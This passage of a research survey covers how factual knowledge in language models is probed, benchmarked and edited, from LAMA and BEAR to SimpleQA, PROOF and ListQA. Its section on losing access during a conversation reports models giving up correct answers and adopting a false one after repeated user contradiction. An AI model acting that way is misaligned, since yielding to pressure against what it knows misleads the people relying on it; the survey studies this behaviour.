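The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest internal score raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the recorded answer had always been among the candidates.

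### What the classifier may add

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a classifier can reveal information that the model never uses. Some of the classifier's success may also come from its own training rather than from the model.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this problem. They trained the classifier on 2,000 questions about other facts, so it could not learn the test answers. They also used only questions the model had answered correctly, pairing its right answer with a wrong one. The pairs were meant to teach the classifier to compare answers to the same question, rather than to recognise questions that are hard for the model.

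The classifier may also have taken another shortcut and learned partly to recognise tidy, typical answers. In its training examples, the right answers were the model's own preferred answers and matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes the output much more random. The recorded answers that the researchers added by hand were also in the database's spelling.

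Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested such surface features on conclusions that models wrote to logic problems. A baseline that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the models' activations did. A similar baseline for the Volvo candidates and the rest of that test would show how much of the 40 per cent comes from the form of the answers.

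In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. But its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger for valid conclusions. Ranking by this preference put a valid conclusion above an invalid one 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for a classifier that used the model's activations. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy to 81.0 per cent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

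Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their cut-off explanation doesn't apply to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates, which a bias towards "yes" doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues also tested reasoning rather than stored facts.

A classifier can also succeed because some questions are hard for every model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. In most cases, classifiers that read a different model's activations did about as well as those that read the model's own, since the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions. On the questions where the models differed, classifiers that read the model's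 own activations did about 5 per cent better for facts and no better for mathematics. So a model's activations contain some information about its recall that other models' activations lack, but much of such a classifier's success can come from the question. Comparing answers to the same question, as $K$ does, removes the question's effect.

### Stored facts that a question doesn't retrieve

Researchers can also look for stored facts without a classifier. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the object of a fact. If a model can continue the passage correctly, they count the fact as "encoded", or stored. In a second version of the task, a question replaces the last sentence. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, using two questions about the object and two "reverse" questions about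 the subject.

Each model gave eight responses to each task. If $g(q)$ is the share of clearly gradable responses to $q$ that were right, $E$ the two tasks with the passage and $Q$ the four questions without it, then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E \qquad\qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

A fact that the model doesn't know counts as a recall failure if the fact is encoded, and as missing if it isn't.

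The test covered 2,150 facts and 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Missing facts were far more common in small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, 85 per cent of the facts were missing from the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 per cent from the 27-billion-parameter model.

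For rare facts, recall was the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least-viewed pages.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 66 per cent of the time. The passage may also reveal the answer, as retrieved paragraphs often did for BERT-large. Calderon and colleagues selected objects that are hard to guess from the passage, but they relied on a language model to do so.

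Their best evidence for stored facts comes from letting the models "think", or write intermediate text, before answering. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and 5 to 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. This difference would be harder to explain if the passage had merely made the answers guessable, because thinking helped the models recall those facts without the passage.

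Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that are otherwise almost unreachable. However, false statements in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely. Ma and Hewitt (2026) report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, but that further training can improve this reasoning.

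### Training a model to retrieve what it has stored

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can improve recall when a model answers without writing any intermediate text. The model generates several answers to a question, and another language model marks each as right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that did better than the rest more probable. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the training could not simply teach the test answers.

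Accuracy rose by an average of about 27 per cent in relative terms. The table compares reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the right answers. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, while PopQA fills fixed templates with Wikidata facts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
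|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 22.3 |

Removing facts shared by the training and test sets doesn't stop a model from learning which answers are common, as the OptiPrompt experiments showed. On PopQA, where each relation has its own template, fine-tuning achieved most of the gain, so such patterns may explain much of it. They explain the Natural Questions results poorly, because fine-tuning had little effect there while reinforcement learning added 13 to 16 points. The gains also carried over when the researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on another, except when SimpleQA, a very hard set, was involved.

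To see which answers improved, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question before the training. Among the questions in Natural Questions that each model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52 per cent of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples. It still corrected 6 to 13 per cent of those where the right answer had never appeared.

After training, one or two samples contained the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples, the trained and untrained models differed little. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training moves answers up from the bottom of the model's list and adds few new ones. But the 256-sample result has the same weakness as BERT's top-hundred score, because a model that guesses among plausible answers will also find many right ones in 256 attempts. The reward may also encourage guessing, because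 it scores a wrong answer no lower than declining to answer.

The method works only if the model sometimes answers correctly, because when every answer in a group is wrong, none is better than the rest and the model has nothing to learn from. This probably explains why SimpleQA scores, which started at 4 to 5 per cent, barely changed.

### Losing access during a conversation

A fact is most clearly stored but inaccessible when the model gave the right answer shortly before. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026), Dutta, Patil and Bajaj started with facts that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted the model up to four times, with growing insistence, until it accepted a particular false answer. From that point, they continued the conversation in several separate ways and asked the question again.

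Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer for 95.8 per cent of the facts it had been tested on and passed. In a follow-up on 46 such cases, it gave the right answer 16 times when the final question came after the whole conversation, and 42 times when it came after only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The final question was the same and the model's parameters were unchanged, so the model can't have lost the facts behind the 26 additional right answers.

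The size of the effect depends on the model. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable. Models that didn't give the right answer didn't always repeat the false one. Across 126 cases from five models with the full conversation, 68 answers were right, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 declined or hedged, and 2 gave something else.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the wording of the final question, using 47 cases in which Llama had given in to milder disagreement. Llama answered correctly 24 times with the original wording and 29 times with a new one. After five neutral exchanges, it answered correctly 33 and 37 times, respectively. These differences between wordings were too small to be reliable, but the wording of the contradiction strongly affected whether models gave in.

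### What would show that a fact is absent

Repeated failure puts only a limit on how probable the right answer is. If a model gives it with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance that an answer with probability $p$ never appears in 128 attempts is below 5 per cent only if $p$ is above about 2.3 per cent. For 1,000 attempts, $p$ must be above about 0.3 per cent. The result applies only to one prompt in one context, and rewording the prompt can reveal further answers.

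Sampling until the right answer appears doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact, because every token has a nonzero probability and any answer will turn up eventually. A better test compares the right object's probability for this subject with its probability for similar subjects where it would be wrong. If the object is no more likely for this subject across many wordings, in passages like those in the training text, and when the model can reason before answering, it is reasonable to conclude that the fact is missing.

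Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *LUMOS*, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about material in that data and compared the results with those for questions about events after 25 March 2025, which the models could not have learned. They removed any question about these later events that a model had answered correctly even once without seeing the options.

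The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still chose the right option for about 44 per cent of the later events, where random choice would give 25 per cent. Choosing the right answer from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored the fact. The same model scored 92.2 per cent on frequently mentioned entities and 68.2 per cent on entities that appeared only once in the training data. Since 68.2 per cent is above the score for later events, one mention may be enough to leave a trace, although the questions about later events came from other sources and may have been harder.

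Searching the training data has limits too. Ye and colleagues looked for exact strings, which can miss a fact worded differently. Finding an entity's name doesn't show that the model learned a particular fact about it. A model can also sometimes infer a fact that no sentence states.

To show that a model lacks a fact, a tester would need to choose one that the training text neither states nor implies, and a set of retrieval tests for it would all have to fail. The same tests should succeed on facts that the training text states about equally obscure subjects. Otherwise, the tests may just be weak. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so events after the cut-off date are the safest examples of missing facts. For an older fact, a tester can usually report only that the model did not retrieve it under the conditions tested. The same applies to a fact that an edit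 seems to have erased, since another prompt may bring back the old answer.

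## How are longer answers and present-day models probed?

LAMA includes only facts whose object is a single token in every model being compared. This rule leaves out complete dates, most people's full names and many numbers, and it became less workable as developers released models that split text in different ways. Testers now have models write out an answer, rank complete statements or choose from a list. These methods cover far more facts, but their scores also depend on things that mattered less in LAMA, such as the length of an answer or a model's tendency to guess.

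### What the single-token rule leaves out

Each model has its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) give the example of "Togo". The standard version of BERT splits it into "To" and "go", while the version that ignores capital letters keeps it whole. Of 194 country names, the rule that an answer must be a single token would exclude 32 per cent for the standard version, 27 per cent for the version that ignores capitals and 88 per cent for RoBERTa.

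Petroni and colleagues chose LAMA's objects to suit the models of 2019, so the same facts often fail the single-token rule for other models. To test RoBERTa-base, Wiland and colleagues would have to discard an average of 63 per cent of the facts in each T-REx relation, with about 90 per cent lost for countries' capitals and all of them for musicians' instruments. LAMA's objects average 2.87 tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, according to *KAMEL*.

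LAMA's shared vocabulary excludes still more facts. Adding one model to a comparison can remove most of a relation's facts, which also changes the scores of the models already being compared.

### Letting the model write the answer

*KAMEL* lets left-to-right models write answers of any length. The test set has 200 questions for each of 234 Wikidata relations, and the recorded answers average almost five tokens. Some answers are whole numbers, such as the number of seasons a television series ran. Dates include only the year.

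When a model can write freely, the scoring program must be able to detect where the answer ends. KAMEL therefore puts up to ten solved questions about other subjects before each test question, for example "What languages does Barack Obama speak? English;Indonesian%". The semicolon separates answers and the percentage sign ends the list. The program splits the model's output at the semicolons and compares each part with every name that Wikidata records for the object, so "USA" counts as "United States of America".

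Each question gets an F1 score. The actor Natalie Portman has five languages on record, so a model that lists English, Spanish, French and Italian, three of which are right, scores 67 per cent.

The best model tested, Meta's OPT-13B from 2022, had an average F1 score of 10.9 per cent with one solved example and 17.6 per cent with ten. Always giving the most common answer would score 9.7 per cent. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, OPT-13B scored 52.9 per cent on LAMA's facts and 24.0 per cent on KAMEL's.

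This 29-point gap can't be attributed to longer answers alone, because the subjects differ too. KAMEL samples its facts at random, so many concern obscure people and places. OPT-13B scored zero on the questions about shared borders, most of which ask about small municipalities.

It also scored zero on years of birth and death. The models always gave a four-digit year of birth, so they had picked up the format from the examples. But OPT-13B was wrong by 59 years on average. Exact matching gives an answer zero whether it is one year off or 433 years off.

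The examples can also lower a score. On questions with three or more right answers, average F1 scores were between 1 and 5 per cent. Most of the randomly chosen examples had only one answer, so they did little to show that the model should list several. KAMEL can test facts with almost any object, a wider range than LAMA allows, but its score depends on both knowing the fact and following a format, and the method doesn't work for masked models such as BERT.

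### Ranking complete statements

Wiland and colleagues developed BEAR to test both kinds of model on answers of any length. For each fact, the tester writes one complete statement per candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". The model counts as right if it finds the true statement the most probable. For a left-to-right model and a statement with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is the log-likelihood

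$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The statements differ only in the candidate, so any difference in score comes from the candidate's own tokens and its effect on the words after it.

A masked model doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence in this way. The tester instead hides the tokens one at a time and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives them, which yields a "pseudo-log-likelihood":

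$$\text{PLL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{the statement with } M_i \text{ hidden})$$

Here $M_i$ contains $w_i$ and any later tokens of the same word. The later tokens are hidden because they can make $w_i$ too easy to predict. If a tokeniser splits "Ravenna" into "Ra", "ven" and "na", a model given both "Ra" and "na" will predict "ven" with near certainty, even if it assigns Ravenna a very low probability as an answer.

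Longer candidates have more terms in the sum. Suppose a left-to-right model reads "Dante was born in" and gives the single token "Florence" a probability of 20 per cent. For "Ravenna", it gives "Ra" 2 per cent, "ven" after "Ra" 60 per cent, and "na" after "Raven" 99 per cent. The table leaves out the words that both statements share.

| Candidate | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Mean per token |
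|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Ravenna | 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.012 | −4.43 | −1.48 |

Florence wins easily by the sum, as it should, since the model assigns it about 17 times the probability of Ravenna. Ravenna wins by the mean because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first. Wiland and colleagues found that the mean tended to lower accuracy, and they recommend the sum. But the sum is also biased, because each extra token can only lower it, so a long official name may lose to a short wrong answer even if the model has learned the fact.

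BEAR contains 7,731 facts in 60 relations. Within a relation, each answer is right for the same number of subjects, so a model that always chooses the same answer scores no better than chance. Most relations have up to 25 candidate answers. BEAR excludes relations in which a subject has several right answers and relations whose answers are likely to change, such as where a person lives. It also excludes subjects whose names give away the answer.

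| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | left-to-right | 13 billion | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | left-to-right | 7 billion | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | left-to-right | 1.6 billion | 26.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | left-to-right | 355 million | 19.0 |
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4 |
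| Random choice | – | – | 4.7 |

RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than GPT-2 medium, a left-to-right model of the same size. LAMA's shared vocabulary made such comparisons difficult, and they are still inexact because a pseudo-log-likelihood is not a true probability.

The scores are averages over three templates per relation, but a template's wording can still greatly affect accuracy. Replacing "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]" lowered BERT-base's accuracy on that relation by about 80 per cent, but caused no such drop in the Llama 2 models.

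The main disadvantage compared with LAMA is that the candidate list reveals the type of answer and includes the right one. Llama 2 13B ranked the true statement above about two dozen others for 66.9 per cent of facts, but it might produce far fewer of these answers without the list.

### Removing facts from the training text

How much a ranking test hints at the right answer depends on the wrong candidates. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured this with models whose training text they controlled. They further trained copies of a small English model (572 million parameters) on different versions of a Persian text collection. They then tested 500 facts in Persian, with five candidates for each.

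In the harder version of the test, the wrong candidates resemble the right one. When the answer is a capital, they include the country's other large cities. In the easier version, they are random objects from the same relation. The table shows percentage accuracy in Persian; random choice would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Similar candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
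| Complete | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without 8 per cent of the text, chosen at random | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |

Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered accuracy on similar candidates by 14 points, while removing about as much unrelated text had no such effect. This is evidence that right answers depend on the facts in the training text, and it is much more direct than any the studies of BERT could offer. With random candidates, the model that had seen no Persian sentence about the subjects still scored 42.4 per cent. Some of its right answers may have come from knowledge carried over from English, but it scored ten points lower with similar candidates, which suggests that looser associations also contributed, such as linking a Persian name with Iranian cities.

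Deleting only the sentences that name both subject and object had a smaller effect. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had connected the two across neighbouring sentences.

The researchers wrote five Persian templates per relation, and the standard deviation of accuracy across them was at most 5.2 points for any model. That is small compared with the 14-point effect, but close to the 6.6-point difference between the complete text and the text without the joint sentences. Averaging each candidate's score over the five templates reduces the effect of template choice. Steady overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, as ParaRel showed for BERT. The researchers scored each candidate by its mean per token, a method Wiland and colleagues advise against, so differences in candidate length may have affected some results.

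### Rare subjects and changing facts

Other tests replace the incomplete sentence with a question, which suits models trained to answer users. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples in 16 relations. The paper measures how well known a subject is by the number of views of its Wikipedia page. An answer counts as right if it contains any of the recorded objects.

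GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B answered 25 per cent. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, the best GPT-3 version scored 19 per cent and GPT-Neo 20B 16 per cent, so most of the larger model's advantage came from well-known subjects. An average score therefore depends heavily on which subjects a test includes. Accuracy also depended on the relation being tested. It was high for questions about countries, regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because names often reveal the answer.

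LAMA also treats every fact as permanent. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced TempLAMA to test facts that change. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each tied to a particular year. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus FC in 2019. A model trained on old and new reports without their dates may spread its probability over several clubs, with none clearly first.

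Dhingra and colleagues trained two copies of T5, a model that can fill a gap with several tokens, on news from 2010 to 2018. For one copy, they put the year in front of each text. On TempLAMA prompts from those years, that copy scored 29.6 per cent and the other scored 28.1. On prompts from 2019 and 2020, the copy trained with years scored 22.2 per cent and the other scored 19.8.

These scores give partial credit to answers that share words with the recorded one. "Juventus" reasonably earns 67 per cent if the recorded answer is "Juventus FC", but "Atlético Madrid", a different club, would earn 50 per cent where the answer is "Real Madrid". TempLAMA also rewards a model that ignores the year. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the right answer to 70.7 per cent of TempLAMA's questions is the most frequent answer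 for that subject.

Researchers still use TempLAMA. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) accepts an answer if the model's most probable continuation contains the recorded name or an alias, and leaves out years with more than one right answer. General tests mostly avoid questions whose answers depend on an unstated date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, either asks about facts that don't change or states the date in the question.

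### Marking free text and allowing "I don't know"

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test developed at OpenAI with 4,326 short questions that have one answer each. About 33 per cent of the answers are dates, 24 per cent are people and 15 per cent are numbers, so most are of kinds that LAMA had to leave out.

Another language model compares each response with the recorded answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names the right footballer but adds that a different one may have scored is marked incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

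If $c$ is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and $a$ the share it attempts, SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of $c$ and $c/a$, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + a}$$

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent of the questions correctly and attempted 99 per cent, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly but attempted only 65 per cent, so its F-score was not much lower, at 35.0.

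A model can still raise its F-score by guessing. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above $F/2$, so a model with an F-score of 40 per cent gains from any guess with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model must be right on more than 90 per cent of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested would have done so.

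In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers and many near-duplicates in the original SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They reduced it to 1,000 questions and gave the numerical ones a range of acceptable answers. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

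Allowing models to decline questions makes it harder to compare what they know. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 per cent. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and asking for their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 per cent to below 1 per cent. Epoch AI now reports simply the share of questions answered correctly, returning to LAMA's rule that a model must always answer. This suits a test of stored knowledge, but it can't show whether a model would decline a user's question when it doesn't know the answer.

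### Multiple choice without a right option

PROOF, by Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), tests both knowledge and abstention with one set of 18,486 multiple-choice questions based on Wikidata as of July 2026. Option A is always "I don't know", option B is always "No correct option", and up to ten specific answers follow. In 1,849 "trap" questions, the researchers removed the right answer, so B is correct.

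Eighteen open-weight models scored between 6.6 and 57.6 per cent on the ordinary questions, where random choice would score 8.6. Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest and chose "I don't know" for most questions. Ministral 3 14B came second with 52.4 per cent, but picked a false answer in 95.7 per cent of the traps. Even the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, recognised only 23 per cent of the traps. A missed trap doesn't prove ignorance, because a model may know the right answer and still tend not to choose B. But these results suggest that models often choose the most plausible option available, which may also explain some of their right answers on ordinary questions.

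PROOF avoids the problem of long answers by asking only for a letter, which most of these models give in a single token. But the score then depends on how well the model handles the format. When Chetvergov and colleagues used a shorter instruction and left the questions and options unchanged, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by 26.5 points and Granite 3.3 8B's rose by 14.8. Both changes are far larger than the variation between templates in the Persian study, which read probabilities directly and didn't require the models to follow instructions. The models in PROOF also answered without intermediate reasoning, and none is among the strongest of 2026.

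Choosing an option is in one respect easier than filling a blank, because a model can select the right name when it would not have produced it. Calderon and colleagues, whose test includes multiple-choice questions, regard choosing as verification, a different form of factual knowledge from generating an answer.

### Questions with many right answers

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) ask models for complete lists, which LAMA can't represent because it records only one object as the answer. Each of their 9,045 questions has three to ten right answers, taken from a Wikipedia table. Some questions also ask for details, such as who received each award nomination and whether they won.

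To score a response, a program first pairs the model's items with the recorded ones to maximize the total overlap in wording. Another language model then judges whether each pair matches, so "NE Patriots" can count as "New England Patriots". Unpaired items count as wrong, and the result is again an F1 score. On a sample that people also graded, the automatic scores correlated with the human scores at 0.965.

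Without intermediate reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 per cent. It reached 44.5 per cent on plain lists and 24.9 per cent on lists with details. To find out whether the models lacked the facts or had trouble assembling the lists, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave some models the Wikipedia page with the answers.

| Model | From memory (%) | With the Wikipedia page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
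| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

The larger models can build the lists when given the facts, so their low scores come mostly from failures of memory. The smallest model also has serious difficulty reading the table and assembling the list. Reasoning before answering raised factual accuracy for every model tested that way, so the models may have stored some of the facts they failed to recall.

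ListQA gives no credit for declining to answer, and the researchers checked each list against only one Wikipedia table. If the table is incomplete, a true answer can count as wrong, as it could in LAMA.

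## How did the probe become a test of knowledge editing?

After an edit, a tester can rerun the same cloze prompt to see whether the answer has changed, and use prompts about other facts to see what else the edit affected. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers adapted LAMA's facts and templates for this kind of test. They first counted correct answers on edited and unedited facts, then added reworded prompts, and later chose as edit targets false answers that a model was unlikely to give before the edit.

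### New answers for T-REx facts

Updating an outdated fact in a language model is harder than overwriting a database entry, because each fact depends on many parameters that also affect other facts. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tested how well a few facts in a model could still be replaced without changing the rest.

They gave a new object to a small number of LAMA's T-REx facts, such as 32. For example, the birthplace of the dancer Natalie Lowe might change from Sydney to London. They drew the new object at random from those recorded for the same relation, so common objects came up more often.

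The researchers used text from LAMA for both training and testing. They put the new object into the Wikipedia sentences that come with the facts, then trained the model on those sentences. One sentence describes Natalie Lowe as "a professional dancer from ___". They then tested the model with LAMA's template, "Natalie Lowe was born in ___", so memorising the training sentence alone was not enough.

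Zhu and colleagues built a second test from zsRE ("zero-shot relation extraction"), a collection that Omer Levy and colleagues published in 2017 for finding facts in text by asking questions. Many of its facts have several questions, so the model might train on "What is the continent that Della Pia Glacier is located?" and be tested on "What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on?" Answers can have several tokens, and Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every token matched.

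The simplest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the sentences with the new objects. Zhu and colleagues also limited how far the parameters could move:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x \in D_M} L(x; \theta) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $D_M$ for the $m$ training sentences about the changed facts. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the new object a high probability. The constraint prevents any parameter from changing by more than $\delta$. Ideally, the researchers would have limited the loss on the unedited facts instead, but checking all of those during training took too much computation.

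The table shows accuracy after 32 edits to BERT-base. The researchers had first trained the model on the original T-REx facts, which raised its accuracy from 28.85 to 50.50 per cent. Each edit changed only one of the model's 12 layers.

| Editing method | Changed facts (%) | Other facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.50 |
| No limit, first layer | 77.50 | 0.37 |
| No limit, sixth layer | 77.50 | 15.09 |
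| No limit, last layer | 82.50 | 1.12 |
| With limit, last layer | 77.84 | 43.40 |

Without the limit, the model learned most of the new answers but lost nearly all the unchanged facts. The same happened to a copy of BERT-base without the extra T-REx training, which scored between 66.25 and 75.00 per cent on the changed facts and below 1 per cent on the others.

Raising the limit, $\delta$, improved accuracy on the changed facts but lowered it on the others. When the researchers edited the first layer of that copy with $\delta = 0.001$, it got 15.63 per cent of the changed facts right and 27.78 per cent of the others. With $\delta = 0.004$, it got 71.25 and 17.69 per cent right. The number of edits also matters. With 512 edits to the T-REx-trained model, accuracy on the other facts was 14.71 per cent when they edited the last layer and 21.06 per cent when they edited the first.

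To choose $\delta$, Zhu and colleagues averaged the two accuracies, which gives the 32 changed facts as much weight as the other 34,007. By this measure, the unlimited edit to the last layer scores 41.8, while the unedited model would score only about 25, assuming it gives none of the new answers. An edit that ruins the model can therefore score higher than no edit at all, so the two accuracies are much more informative separately.

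Some of the new answers also required no earlier knowledge. A network that started with random parameters still gave the new object for about 20 per cent of the changed facts.

### Comparing answers before and after

Accuracy on the other facts doesn't show how many answers an edit changes, because it stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. About half of BERT-base's answers were wrong before the edit. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compared the edited model's answers with the original model's. Their "retain accuracy" is the share of other questions to which the model gives the same answer as before, whether right or wrong. They argued that keeping these answers the same matters for models already in use, because people may have carefully analysed and tested them.

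They measured the loss of accuracy separately. In one experiment, they fine-tuned all the layers of BART, a model that writes out its answers, to change its answer to a zsRE question. Only 67.55 per cent of its other answers stayed the same, but its accuracy fell by just 4.5 per cent in relative terms.

De Cao and colleagues also tested whether an edit made with one wording carried over to other wordings. They took a version of BERT-base that classifies claims as true or false and edited it to reverse individual classifications. Fine-tuning only the first layer worked for every edited claim and preserved 99.44 per cent of the other classifications, but it changed the classification of only 42.24 per cent of the reworded claims.

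The earlier T-REx test used different sentences for training and testing, so accuracy on the changed facts measured what later papers call generalisation. That accuracy, 77.84 per cent, isn't directly comparable with the success rates reported by De Cao and colleagues, who tested edits on the exact inputs used to make them.

The quality of the rewordings affects the result. De Cao and colleagues made most of theirs by back-translation, as Jiang and colleagues had done for LPAQA. They chose zsRE because it also has rewordings written by people. Every editing method scored higher on zsRE with the human rewordings than with the automatic ones. Fine-tuning the first layer, for example, scored 93.59 per cent with the human rewordings and 89.86 per cent with the automatic ones. The researchers suspect that the translation program sometimes changed the meaning or produced awkward questions.

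*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) measured edit success differently, with two rates. The "change rate" is how often the model stops giving the old answer, and the "success rate" is how often the intended new answer becomes its top answer. If an edit is meant to change Dante's birthplace from Florence to Ravenna and the model then answers "Rome", the edit counts toward the change rate but not the success rate. The test used ten facts per relation that the model already answered correctly, so there was always an old answer to replace.

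The same paper measured side effects separately for prompts with the edited relation and prompts with other relations. For example, an edit to one birthplace might disturb other birthplaces but not capitals. The paper measured the rise in perplexity, which increases as the model gives the correct text a lower probability, rather than counting wrong answers. A rise in perplexity can reveal damage before the model's top answer changes.

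*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave the requirements names that many later papers use. Suppose an editor changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. The edit has *reliability* if the model gives the new answer to this question, *generality* if it also gives the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and *locality* if its answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for, stays the same.

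De Cao and colleagues had used two of these words differently. For them, "reliability" included leaving other facts alone, and "generality" meant that a method works on models that have not been prepared for editing. The meaning of "edit success" also varies. Mitchell and colleagues used it for average accuracy over the edit question and its rewordings together. A model that always answers the edit question correctly but fails half the rewordings could get the same score as one that makes its mistakes evenly across both.

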